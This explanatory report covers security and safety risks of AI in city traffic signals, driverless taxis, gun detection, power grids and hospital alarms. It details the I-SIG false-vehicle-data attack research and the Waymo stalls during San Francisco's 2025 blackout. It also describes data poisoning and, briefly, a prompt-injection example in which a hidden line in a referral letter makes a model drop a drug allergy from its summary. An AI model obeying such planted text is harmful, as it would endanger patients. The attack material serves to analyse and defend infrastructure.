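# Securing AI in city traffic, public safety, power and health services: shared and different risks

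## What AI does in city services, and how it can fail or be attacked

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does routine work in city services. It times traffic signals, drives taxis, searches camera images for guns, monitors emergency calls, forecasts electricity demand, and warns hospital staff that a patient may be getting worse. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Some newer ones use large language models, the software behind chatbots, which take in text and produce more.

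Researchers have mostly studied these uses one at a time. *Artificial Intelligence for Smart Cities* (John, Raj and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 92 publications, criticizes much of the work for treating mobility or governance in isolation. Yet the services share weak points. Software that acts on whatever a roadside sensor, substation meter or hospital bedside monitor reports will also act on errors from a broken device and on forged signals. The services differ in who can access the devices and how long people have to notice an error before it does harm.

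### What the systems do today

Many traffic signals still use fixed timings. In Bangkok, 433 of the 578 junctions with signals do, and only 74 have AI-based control, according to the news site Kurrant. i24NEWS's *Can AI put an end to traffic jams?* (2026) describes the Israeli company NoTraffic, whose cameras and radar detect cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians so that software can adjust the signals to current traffic. In San Anselmo, California, a controller simulates the junction up to ten times a second and picks a timing from a list of allowable plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes this system and reports about 30 percent less time spent in traffic there.

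A larger trial began on May 4, 2026, when California's transport department, Caltrans, put nine signals in Monterey County under adaptive control for a five-year pilot, announced in its *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026). The software adjusts the timing within "guardrails" that the vendor, Miovision, set with Caltrans' input. *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), a presentation to the county's transport agency, TAMC, gives the first field measurements, which were mixed. The westbound drive at the morning peak took 43 minutes 48 seconds on a day in March and 38 minutes 8 seconds on a day in May. An afternoon run slowed from 28 minutes 56 seconds to 33 minutes 9 seconds, and drivers on the side streets waited longer.

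Driverless taxis leave more to the software, which does the driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). When the software meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can ask a remote worker for help and then use or discard the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter, about four for every hundred rides.

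In public safety, AI is used to look for guns in security camera images. The American company ZeroEyes runs its software on customers' existing cameras. According to ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection*, trained staff check each image the software flags, and only if they agree with it do they alert the customer and, where appropriate, the emergency services. In June 2026, an Illinois school district with more than 5,500 students announced that it was adding the system alongside its metal detectors and guards, as Security Magazine's *Thornton Township High School District Implements ZeroEyes* (2026) reported. Emergency call centres use AI that can transcribe and translate what a caller says, or listen for signs of a particular emergency, such as cardiac arrest, and prompt the call-taker, who still decides whom to send.

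Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. Otherwise, the frequency of the current drifts from its set value (50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country), and past a certain point equipment disconnects to protect itself. Network operators therefore forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants hours or days ahead, often with machine learning, and use the forecasts to decide which power stations to run. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, noted in joint guidance in December 2025 that vendors were also selling devices with built-in models that predict grid frequency. Government Technology reported that a US Department of Homeland Security press release listed stabilizing power grids among the things AI was already doing, but that description does not make clear how much the software controls and how much it only predicts.

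Hospital alarms use a model that combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's electronic record into a risk score. The score might estimate the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill quickly. When the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets a warning. Hospitals also use language models to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarize long records and answer medical questions. A clinician should read the output before relying on it.

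### Acting, advising and raising an alarm

These systems differ in whether a person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. In Bangkok, an adaptive AI system sets the signals at 74 upgraded junctions, so a bad setting affects traffic immediately. Kurrant reported that Google's Project Green Light, which came to the city in February 2025, analyses driving data from Google Maps and proposes new timings to the city's engineers. An engineer would have to approve a bad proposal before it could affect traffic.

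A system that only raises alarms can fail by raising a false one or by missing a real event. Missed events are harder to find, because staff have no particular reason to review the patients or images that triggered no alarm. False alarms do their damage more slowly, as people learn to disregard alarms. A school security director in West Virginia said that a neighbouring district's gun detector had produced so many false alarms that staff "ultimately ignored the alarms". SecurityInformed carried the remark in publicity for a competing product, so it is weak evidence about that detector, but it is plausible that frequent false alarms would have this effect.

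In practice, an AI system that only gives advice is close to being in control when nobody has time to question that advice. Waymo reverses the usual roles, with software driving the car and humans advising the software.

### Operational technology, safety and security

Engineers distinguish operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as signals, switches and pumps, from information technology (IT), which covers ordinary office systems. The Purdue Model, a common way to picture the two, arranges them in levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that drive them are at level 1, and the screens and servers staff use to supervise a site are at levels 2 and 3. Business networks are at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may use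 data exported from the lower levels.

The distinction between IT and operational technology matters because an office can usually go a night without email, but a substation cannot run without its switches. However, it is a poor guide to danger. A sepsis alarm runs on the hospital's records system, which is IT by any definition, yet a patient can die if the alarm fails to sound.

Safety is freedom from physical harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against deliberate interference. A self-driving taxi that brakes too late on a wet road is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it, and a thief who copies a patient database has breached the hospital's security without injuring anyone. The two goals can also conflict, as when a password on a drug pump keeps strangers out but slows down a nurse in a hurry.

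### Kinds of risk

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidelines on AI for the operators of critical infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* gives the three categories of risk as follows:

- "Attacks Using AI", where someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up an attack. An intruder might have a language model write the code that breaks into a power company.
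- "Attacks Targeting AI Systems", where the AI is the thing under attack, as when someone feeds a signal controller forged traffic.
- "Failures in AI Design and Implementation", which need no enemy. A hospital may buy a model that its maker tuned on a quite different set of patients.

The standing of the DHS guidelines is uncertain. The department wrote them under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to Hogan Lovells' law firm note *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Revoking the order removed the instruction behind the guidelines but did not automatically cancel them, because they are advice. Their categories are still useful for sorting cases.

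They don't clearly cover one common event, an ordinary breach of the network the AI runs on. If criminals lock a hospital's records system for ransom, the sepsis alarm stops working along with everything else. The attack requires neither AI nor a flaw in the model, and the criminals may not know that the hospital uses AI. This may be the most likely of the four for an operator to face.

### Terms for what goes wrong and what prevents harm

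An attacker can manipulate an AI system through the data it takes in. *False data* are invented or altered readings or messages that an attacker feeds to a working system to change its decisions. For example, an attacker could turn a traffic signal green by reporting a queue of cars that does not exist. *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from so that it later makes errors. An insider might lower a utility's stored demand readings for hot evenings, so that the next forecasting model predicts too little demand at those times. *Prompt injection* is text planted in what a language model reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, an attacker could hide a line in a referral letter instructing the model to leave a drug allergy out of its summary.

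Other errors occur without an attacker. *Drift* is a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data. For example, West Allis, Wisconsin, expects motorway rebuilding to push traffic onto its streets through 2028, and a model trained on earlier traffic would misjudge the changed patterns.

The *base rate* is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. For guns on camera it is minute: ZeroEyes put the number of frames in its 2026 figures at more than seven trillion by the end of October, and almost none of them can have shown a gun. The base rate largely determines the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and the base rate is *b*, then

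positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A vendor's accuracy figure means little until the buyer knows how rare the event is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand. If it scans a million scenes, ten of which contain a gun, it raises nine correct alarms and about a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. If a detector with the same error rates screens a million patients, 5 percent of whom have sepsis, about 98 percent of its alarms are right.

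Four kinds of protection come up repeatedly. One is a *human check*, a person who must confirm, or can cancel, what the AI proposes, such as the ZeroEyes staff who look at each image.

A *safe state* is a condition a system can enter that does little harm while someone deals with a fault. For a Waymo car it is usually a stop, and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the car stopping when the software determines that this is the safest course. Whether every stop counts as a safe state is open to dispute. The industry's term is "minimal risk condition", and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has called for its definition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguished reaching such a condition from simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. The problem is worse for electricity networks, because cutting the power protects the equipment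 but leaves customers without electricity.

A *fallback* is the older automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI is off or has failed, such as a junction's fixed timing plan. An *independent limit* is a separate device or rule that blocks dangerous outputs whatever the AI commands. For example, many signal cabinets contain a monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting streams of traffic get a green light together. The guardrails on Highway 68 are also limits, but TAMC does not describe them as separate from the adaptive system, so a fault or an intruder in that system might bypass them.

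### Five questions for every case

A traffic light and a sepsis alarm have little in common on the surface. Five questions make their failures comparable:

1. What does the AI decide, or advise?
2. Who can influence its inputs?
3. How fast does an error do harm?
4. What stands between the error and the harm?
5. What happens when someone switches the AI off?

The second question is *threat exposure*, meaning who can reach a system or its inputs, how, and what they would gain. Anyone can carry an odd-shaped object past a street camera, but very few people can touch the instruments inside a substation. An attacker who breaks into the network may not need physical access to them.

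How much a human check helps depends on how quickly the AI's output takes effect. An engineer can take until the next day to decide on a proposed signal timing plan, and a grid operator has some hours to question tomorrow's forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. In that case, only a safe state or an independent limit is fast enough.

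Operators can easily neglect the last question, since a fallback deteriorates while nobody is using it. The two agencies point out that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Signal timing plans also become outdated. West Allis, which now has AI timing at twelve junctions, described the change in September 2026 as a shift away from periodic retiming. If its engineers stop updating the old plans, a failure years from now would return those junctions to timings designed for past traffic.

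## Traffic signals: false vehicle data and the controller that believes it

The old timing plans that West Allis keeps in reserve give each direction a fixed green time, regardless of how many cars are waiting. Under adaptive control, software continually recalculates the green times from current traffic. The junction usually runs better, but its timing then depends on data from outside the signal cabinet, some of which strangers can supply.

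### How an adaptive signal chooses its greens

Wire loops under the road, or radar units and cameras on the signal poles, detect vehicles as they approach or wait. In some newer systems, cars also report their position and speed by radio. The software uses these data to estimate how long each queue is and when each approaching car will reach the stop line. It then picks the order and length of the green lights, usually to minimize total delay. A car's delay is the time it takes to get through the junction minus the time it would need at the speed limit on an empty road. The software sends its choice to the signal controller, the box that switches the lamps, and soon starts again with new data.

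Engineers set a minimum and maximum length for each green, and follow it with a yellow and a short all-red period so that late cars can clear the junction. San Anselmo's list of allowable plans is a tighter limit of the same kind.

Engineers can build the software that chooses green lights in two quite different ways. In an optimiser, they write down how queues form and clear, and the program searches possible timings for the one with the least predicted delay. A learned controller follows a rule that no engineer wrote, typically developed through reinforcement learning. The software tries out timings in a simulator, receives a score after each (for example, a lower one when more cars are waiting), and adjusts itself until its choices tend to score well.

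### One false arrival

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, a 2018 security conference paper by Chen, Yin and colleagues, describes an attack on the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a signal optimiser sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses the position and speed that connected vehicles broadcast by radio. In earlier tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, it had cut total delay by 26.6 percent.

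The assumed attacker has one car, a laptop and some knowledge of the junction's layout and settings. The car need not even be in traffic, and could sit at a nearby petrol station. Its owner has tampered with the radio unit or with the electronics that feed it. A national certificate system signs every message, and the researchers assumed that it works, so the attacker cannot pose as somebody else's car or as fifty cars. What the attacker can do is send a false position and speed under the car's true identity. A valid signature proves who sent a message and nothing about whether the contents are true. (Power networks have a similar problem with false readings.)

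One car among the hundred or so around a junction made a large difference to I-SIG, even though the program minimises everyone's delay, because the developers had limited it to planning two stages, which cover every direction once. They had a good practical reason for the limit, as the calculation has to finish within the minimum green time, usually five to seven seconds. On their roadside computers, two stages took about 1.2 seconds and three took more than three seconds, which they thought too risky.

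A two-stage plan gives each direction only one green. The program also first selects the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares delays only among those plans. A car that will arrive very late therefore holds the green open, however many others are waiting. The researchers call this the "last vehicle advantage".

In an invented example, a main road's green can last up to 40 seconds, and its last real car will pass at second 10. Twelve cars are waiting on the side street. Changing over takes 6 seconds, so the side street should get its green at second 16. If a false message reports a car that will reach the main-road stop line at second 35, the program keeps the main road green until then, and the side street waits until second 41. The false message delays each of the twelve drivers by 25 seconds, a total of five minutes.

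If the program could plan a second green for the main road, it could serve the side street from second 16 to second 40, at two seconds a car, and return to the main road at second 46. The phantom car would count as waiting 11 seconds, far less than the 300 seconds of delay for the other cars, so the program would postpone serving it.

To test the real system, Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, tried every possible false report in each, and kept the most damaging. With two-stage planning, the attack increased delay in 99.9 percent of the snapshots, by 68.1 percent on average. With five-stage planning, the average increase was 11.5 percent. Without an attack, though, two-stage planning caused only 6.5 percent more delay than five-stage planning, so the developers had little reason to worry about the setting during ordinary testing.

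The researchers concluded that a junction using I-SIG has longer delays when attacked than a junction without I-SIG. I-SIG cuts delay to 73.4 percent of its original level, and the attack increases that reduced delay by 68.1 percent, bringing it to 123.4 percent of the original. This figure combines a benefit measured in earlier tests with a harm from a simulation of a generic junction, so it would be a poor guide to delay on any particular street.

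 The 68.1 percent is the firmer figure, since it compares the same simulated traffic with and without the attack.

### Phantom queues in mixed traffic

Those results assume that every car broadcasts. When fewer than 95 percent do, I-SIG estimates where the other cars are. It finds the stopped broadcasting car farthest from the stop line and fills the lane from there to the front with a queue, at one car per 6.56 metres. A false report of one stopped car 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore makes I-SIG count about thirty cars that don't exist.

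Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated copy of a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted there between 4 and 5 pm one day in May 2017. They ran the attack for an hour, repeating it each time I-SIG planned its green lights. They used the false late arrival against two-stage planning and the phantom queue against five-stage planning in mixed traffic.

| Share of cars that broadcast | Added delay, two-stage planning | Added delay, five-stage planning |
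|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly eliminates the weakness when every car broadcasts, but it coincides with the worst results in the experiment when only some do. The software can postpone the same car again in the next round, so delays accumulate. Left-turning cars overflowed their short lane and blocked the lane beside it. The software then counted more than 80 cars in the through lanes, many of which did not exist, and gave the left turn only its minimum green, which made the jam self-reinforcing.

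In one run, the blockage began after about 19 minutes, cleared ten minutes later and returned within a minute. From when it first began to the end of the hour, about 22 percent of arriving cars took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

Cities will also have mixed traffic for a long time. The Department of Transportation expected it to take 25 to 30 years from a rule requiring radios in new cars until 95 percent of vehicles had them, and it withdrew its proposed rule in 2023. The slow uptake does limit how many junctions depend on messages from these radios.

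The experiment was limited to one hour's traffic at one real junction layout, and it assumed the attacker knew the control program. It was run in simulation because jamming a real junction would have been unethical. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption about the attacker's knowledge in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*. Their attacker has no access to the control logic, but trains a surrogate, a model that imitates it, and uses this to choose the false data. They tested the attack on I-SIG too. Keeping the program secret is therefore a weak defence if outsiders can observe the data the controller receives and which lights turn green.

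### What changes with a learned controller

The 68.1 percent figure does not carry over to learned controllers. The last vehicle advantage comes from a planning limit and a rule about unserved cars, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning may have neither. It could be less sensitive to a single false arrival, or more sensitive to some other input that never came up in training.

The cause of a weakness is harder to find in a neural network than in I-SIG. Chen and colleagues read I-SIG's signal plans and traced the problem to one number that an engineer could change. A neural network's behaviour depends on many thousands of numbers, none of which alone sets how long to hold a green for a late car. Repairing it usually means retraining and retesting it. An attacker who can alter the traffic records or simulator used for training can also poison what the controller learns. I-SIG doesn't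 have this second vulnerability because its optimiser uses no training data.

A surrogate attack seems as feasible against a learned controller as against an optimiser, because it needs only examples of inputs and outputs. But buyers can also use the researchers' method to test a controller. I-SIG uses eight signal directions and arrival times from 0 to 130 seconds, so there are 1,048 possible false arrivals for each snapshot of traffic. That is few enough to try them all on any controller, learned or not, and buyers can ask the vendor for the worst result as well as the average.

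### What the conflict monitor can stop

American signal cabinets contain a conflict monitor, which guards against conflicting greens. It measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it works from what they are actually showing. A technician sets in advance which greens may appear together. If two forbidden greens stay on together for around half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and switches the junction to flashing red, which drivers must treat as a stop sign. The flashing normally continues until a technician comes to reset the monitor.

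The monitor is a good independent safeguard against conflicting greens, the worst failure a signal can have. A hacked adaptive program, a badly trained one or a burnt-out switch could each produce them, and the monitor responds in the same way whatever the cause.

The monitor does not protect against the phantom car in the example above. The main road had a green, the side street had a red, and the changeover ran its full length, so every lamp was correct. The only problem was that the 35-second green served an empty road, which the monitor could not detect because it has no data on queues.

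The maximum green time limits the damage. According to Chen and colleagues, hardware enforces I-SIG's minimum and maximum green times, and their attack worked within those limits. A city could lower the maximum to restrict an attacker further, but a busy road would then lose green time it needs at rush hour.

A busy junction handles fewer cars when its signals flash red and drivers treat it as an all-way stop, so an intruder who could trigger the safety monitor on purpose would cause a traffic jam. The monitor also needs electricity, which San Francisco's dark signals lacked in December 2025.

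### Checking messages against the road

Since the monitor cannot catch false traffic data, the data has to be checked earlier. Chen and colleagues proposed comparing cars' messages with sensors that the city controls, such as the loops already under the stop line at many junctions. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed this idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, combining roadside sensors with "traffic invariants", relations that must hold in real traffic. For instance, if messages report thirty cars queuing in a lane, many of them should cross the loop soon after the light turns green. An attacker would have to falsify the loop's readings as well as the radio messages.

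I-SIG had no such second source on the attacking car. Checking the messages alone would probably fail, because the attacker can make the false journey look normal. The other remedies in the 2018 paper were faster roadside computers and better algorithms for mixed traffic. The results above suggest that installing faster computers without better algorithms would be a mistake.

Roadside sensors are also vulnerable to physical damage because people can reach them with a ladder. In 2026 a British group calling itself the Blade Runners began damaging the detectors on traffic signals, believing they were weapons or surveillance devices. In a May statement, *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford*, Lincolnshire County Council put the cost of repairing two sets of lights at about £8,000 and mentioned around 200 vandalised detector units in Cambridgeshire.

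By September, IBTimes UK's *UK Conspiracy Theorists Cut Traffic Scanner Wires Over 'Surveillance' Fears* (2026) was reporting attacks in several parts of Britain. The Guardian reported that in Ilfracombe, Devon, on August 28, a woman climbed a stepladder and cut a detector's wires while a man held the ladder. According to Enikos' *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek summary of the Guardian's report, police arrested a woman of about 60 and a man of about 70 and released them on bail.

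The headline of Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026) may overstate the number of junctions affected. The Cambridgeshire figure counts detector units, and one junction can have several. The damage in Sleaford, for example, included ten sensors on two sets of lights. The councils also do not describe these signals as using AI. The detectors are ordinary equipment that all kinds of adaptive systems rely on.

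The consequences depend on the fallback. Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism*, from September 2026, warned that signals with damaged detectors may have to return to fixed timings, which would lengthen delays and make the signals less responsive to pedestrians and cyclists. Lincolnshire's signals engineer added that drivers at an inefficient junction may be tempted to run a red light, which a conflict monitor cannot prevent.

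Even so, a cut wire may do less harm than a false message. The council can see that the detector is dead and use the old fixed plan, whereas false data leave the adaptive program running and appearing to work normally. As a rough comparison, if I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6 percent, switching it off raises delay by about 36 percent from that lower level, while the false late arrival raised it by 68 percent. An operator who suspected such an attack would do better to switch I-SIG off, provided somebody had kept the fixed plan up to date.

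### Tampering with the equipment itself

In the I-SIG experiment, Chen and colleagues assumed that the city's own equipment was secure. But they noted that an earlier study of working American signals had found controllers with passwords so weak that an attacker could take them over remotely, with no need for false vehicle data.

In April 2025, tampering with crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, showed that the buttons were weakly protected. Pedestrians who pressed them heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, apparently made with AI, instead of the usual recordings. The signal timing did not change, but a blind pedestrian may rely on the usual recording to know when to cross, and a conflict monitor would not detect the tampering because it checks only the lamps.

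Hale (2026) reported in *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* that researchers at Georgia Tech began working with the state's transport department in December 2025 to find such weaknesses across Georgia. They are studying the small industrial computers that, among other things, raise and lower the gates on reversible lanes, where traffic runs one way in the morning and the other way later. A wrong command to the gates could send cars towards each other, and the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet does not cover those gates. The team uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to learn how the devices normally behave and to experiment without touching a live road.

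The researchers are also evaluating machine learning that would flag irregular data as a possible attack. This work is still a proof of concept, and false alarms will be hard to avoid because real intrusions are rare compared with crashes, storms and broken sensors. The department is testing AI to detect crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers on its cameras, and it expects to automate more of its responses statewide. That automation could let an intruder affect many junctions at once, instead of having to attack them one at a time.

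## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, after a fire cut the power and traffic signals went dark in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis made more than 1,500 long stops on the city's streets. A few of these stops held up firefighters and an ambulance. No attacker was involved, and each car did more or less what its designers intended.

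### From noon to six o'clock

A fire broke out at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. About 130,000 homes and businesses, roughly 30 percent of the city, lost power, according to Fortune. The traffic signals' conflict monitors also lost power.

Drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everybody halts and then takes turns. Waymo's software follows the same rule, but in some cases the car waits at the junction and asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week after the blackout, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

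Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still out.

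Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, later explained that the company did not cancel trips at once because it tries to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reported that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had also been too optimistic. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

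### 1,593 stops, but not 1,593 cars

A committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo and city officials on March 2, 2026. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number of "confused robotaxis". Neither number can be right, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, and only 829 of them were in the blackout area at any time between noon and 11 pm.

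Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is just under two for each of the 829 cars. Waymo at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

The count is too broad because it includes stops in ordinary congestion, and in over 96 percent of the stops the car drove on by itself. It also hides the worst cases by counting a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Counted at two minutes each, the stops total at least 53 hours. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

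Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, more than four for every long stop, so most crossings probably went well. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that had to be retrieved by hand, while a Waymo spokesperson told KQED the number was 62. Firefighters or police moved two of the cars, by Waymo's count. In its account of the hearing, The Voice of San Francisco wrote that city crews moved "many", but SFCTA says only "at least two", and KQED updated its story to clarify this point.

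### How the wait for an answer grows

About 70 remote workers were on duty for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide. An example with invented numbers shows how that many workers can be plenty on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout.

Suppose a city has 20 workers available and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 15 requests come in each minute and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, 25 come in each minute, so the line grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are in line, and a car that joins then waits seven and a half minutes. After an hour, the line is 300 cars long and the wait is 15 minutes. The wait keeps growing as long as requests arrive at that rate, even though the staff are as quick as before and every car is working as designed.

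The size of a real fleet limits the line, since a car waiting in it sends no new requests. If the 25 requests a minute come from 800 moving cars, each car sends one about every 32 minutes. The line then levels off at 160 stopped cars, because the other 640 send only 20 requests a minute, the rate at which they are answered. Each stop lasts eight minutes. If more signals fail and each moving car needs help twice as often, every 16 minutes, the line levels off at 480 cars and the length of each stop triples to 24 minutes.

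Stopped cars can also block each other, which the example leaves out. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. If a worker answers a request from a boxed-in car, that car still can't move until someone also answers the request from the car in front of it.

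Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, but Waymo attributed the delays in its filing to the number of requests. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the people answering the requests were in the Philippines, and Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. Waymo is probably right, because the distance adds only about a tenth of a second to each signal and the cars had been waiting for minutes. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* summarizes a Waymo letter that puts the median one-way signal delay at about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centres.

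Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. The queue example supports this advice, since a backlog that builds for half an hour is half the size of one that builds for an hour. But suspending rides would not have ended the requests immediately, because cars returning to the depot would still have had to cross intersections with dark signals.

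Koopman's distinction is not clear-cut. Engineers chose to have the software ask for confirmation at dark signals, which worked only while few cars needed an answer at the same time. In everyday driving, cars mostly run into problems independently, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem within minutes, so the average request rate is a poor guide to how many staff are needed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was not rare, because "California loses power all the time."

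### From power to traffic to emergency response

While the cars waited for remote workers, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The surge that left cars stuck waiting for an answer therefore also made them hard to report.

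At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a firefighter at one scene had to leave the crew's work to deal with a Waymo car that had come too close.

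The streets would have been congested even without robotaxis. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, rail services ran a reduced timetable, and the city advised people to stay at home. None of the published figures separate the congestion Waymo added from the congestion the dark traffic signals caused, so the 40 minutes and the blocked fire crews are better evidence of harm than the general gridlock.

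Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. The mayor reached the company's executives almost immediately, Carroll said, but a city cannot rely on its mayor to call about every stuck car. Her department and the fire department also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing, but he admitted that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

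### Whether the cars had stopped safely

Pausing at a dark junction until somebody confirms the way is clear may be sensible for one car, but it is a poor safe state when hundreds of cars may do it and an ambulance is coming. Firefighters have had the same problem on ordinary days. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described fire engines facing a Waymo car that detects the siren and stops where it is.

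Smith connects this to the industry's scale of driving automation. A "level 4" system must be able to reach a safe condition without human help, while a "level 3" system may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that merely pauses in a live lane instead of reaching a safe condition is arguably level 3. The label matters because a company that depends on people to get its cars moving has to plan for times when those people are overwhelmed or unreachable. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had called for such planning, with city officials taking part.

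### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to remote staff. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the supervisors that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals. An internal alert also warns managers when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, so they can act sooner. Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for large incidents but gave no numbers.

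In the queue example, the regional mark would help more than a few extra workers because it prevents most of the requests. But it also removes the human check at junctions where Waymo once thought that check prudent. The mark is also a new input that affects every car in the area at once, so the company has to control carefully who can set it.

### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

On July 4 more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, limiting where people could hail a car, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

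Reports of stalled cars still reached the centre more than two hours before the 9:30 pm show. Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic, tow trucks could not get through, and clearing the cars took two hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and that jammed streets trapped public shuttle buses. Some drivers sat behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

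The causes are only partly known. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures in a statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*). The city's own crowd and traffic planning also drew criticism (KTVU, *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*). Lurie wrote to the state that manual overrides, which let first responders move a car themselves, reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

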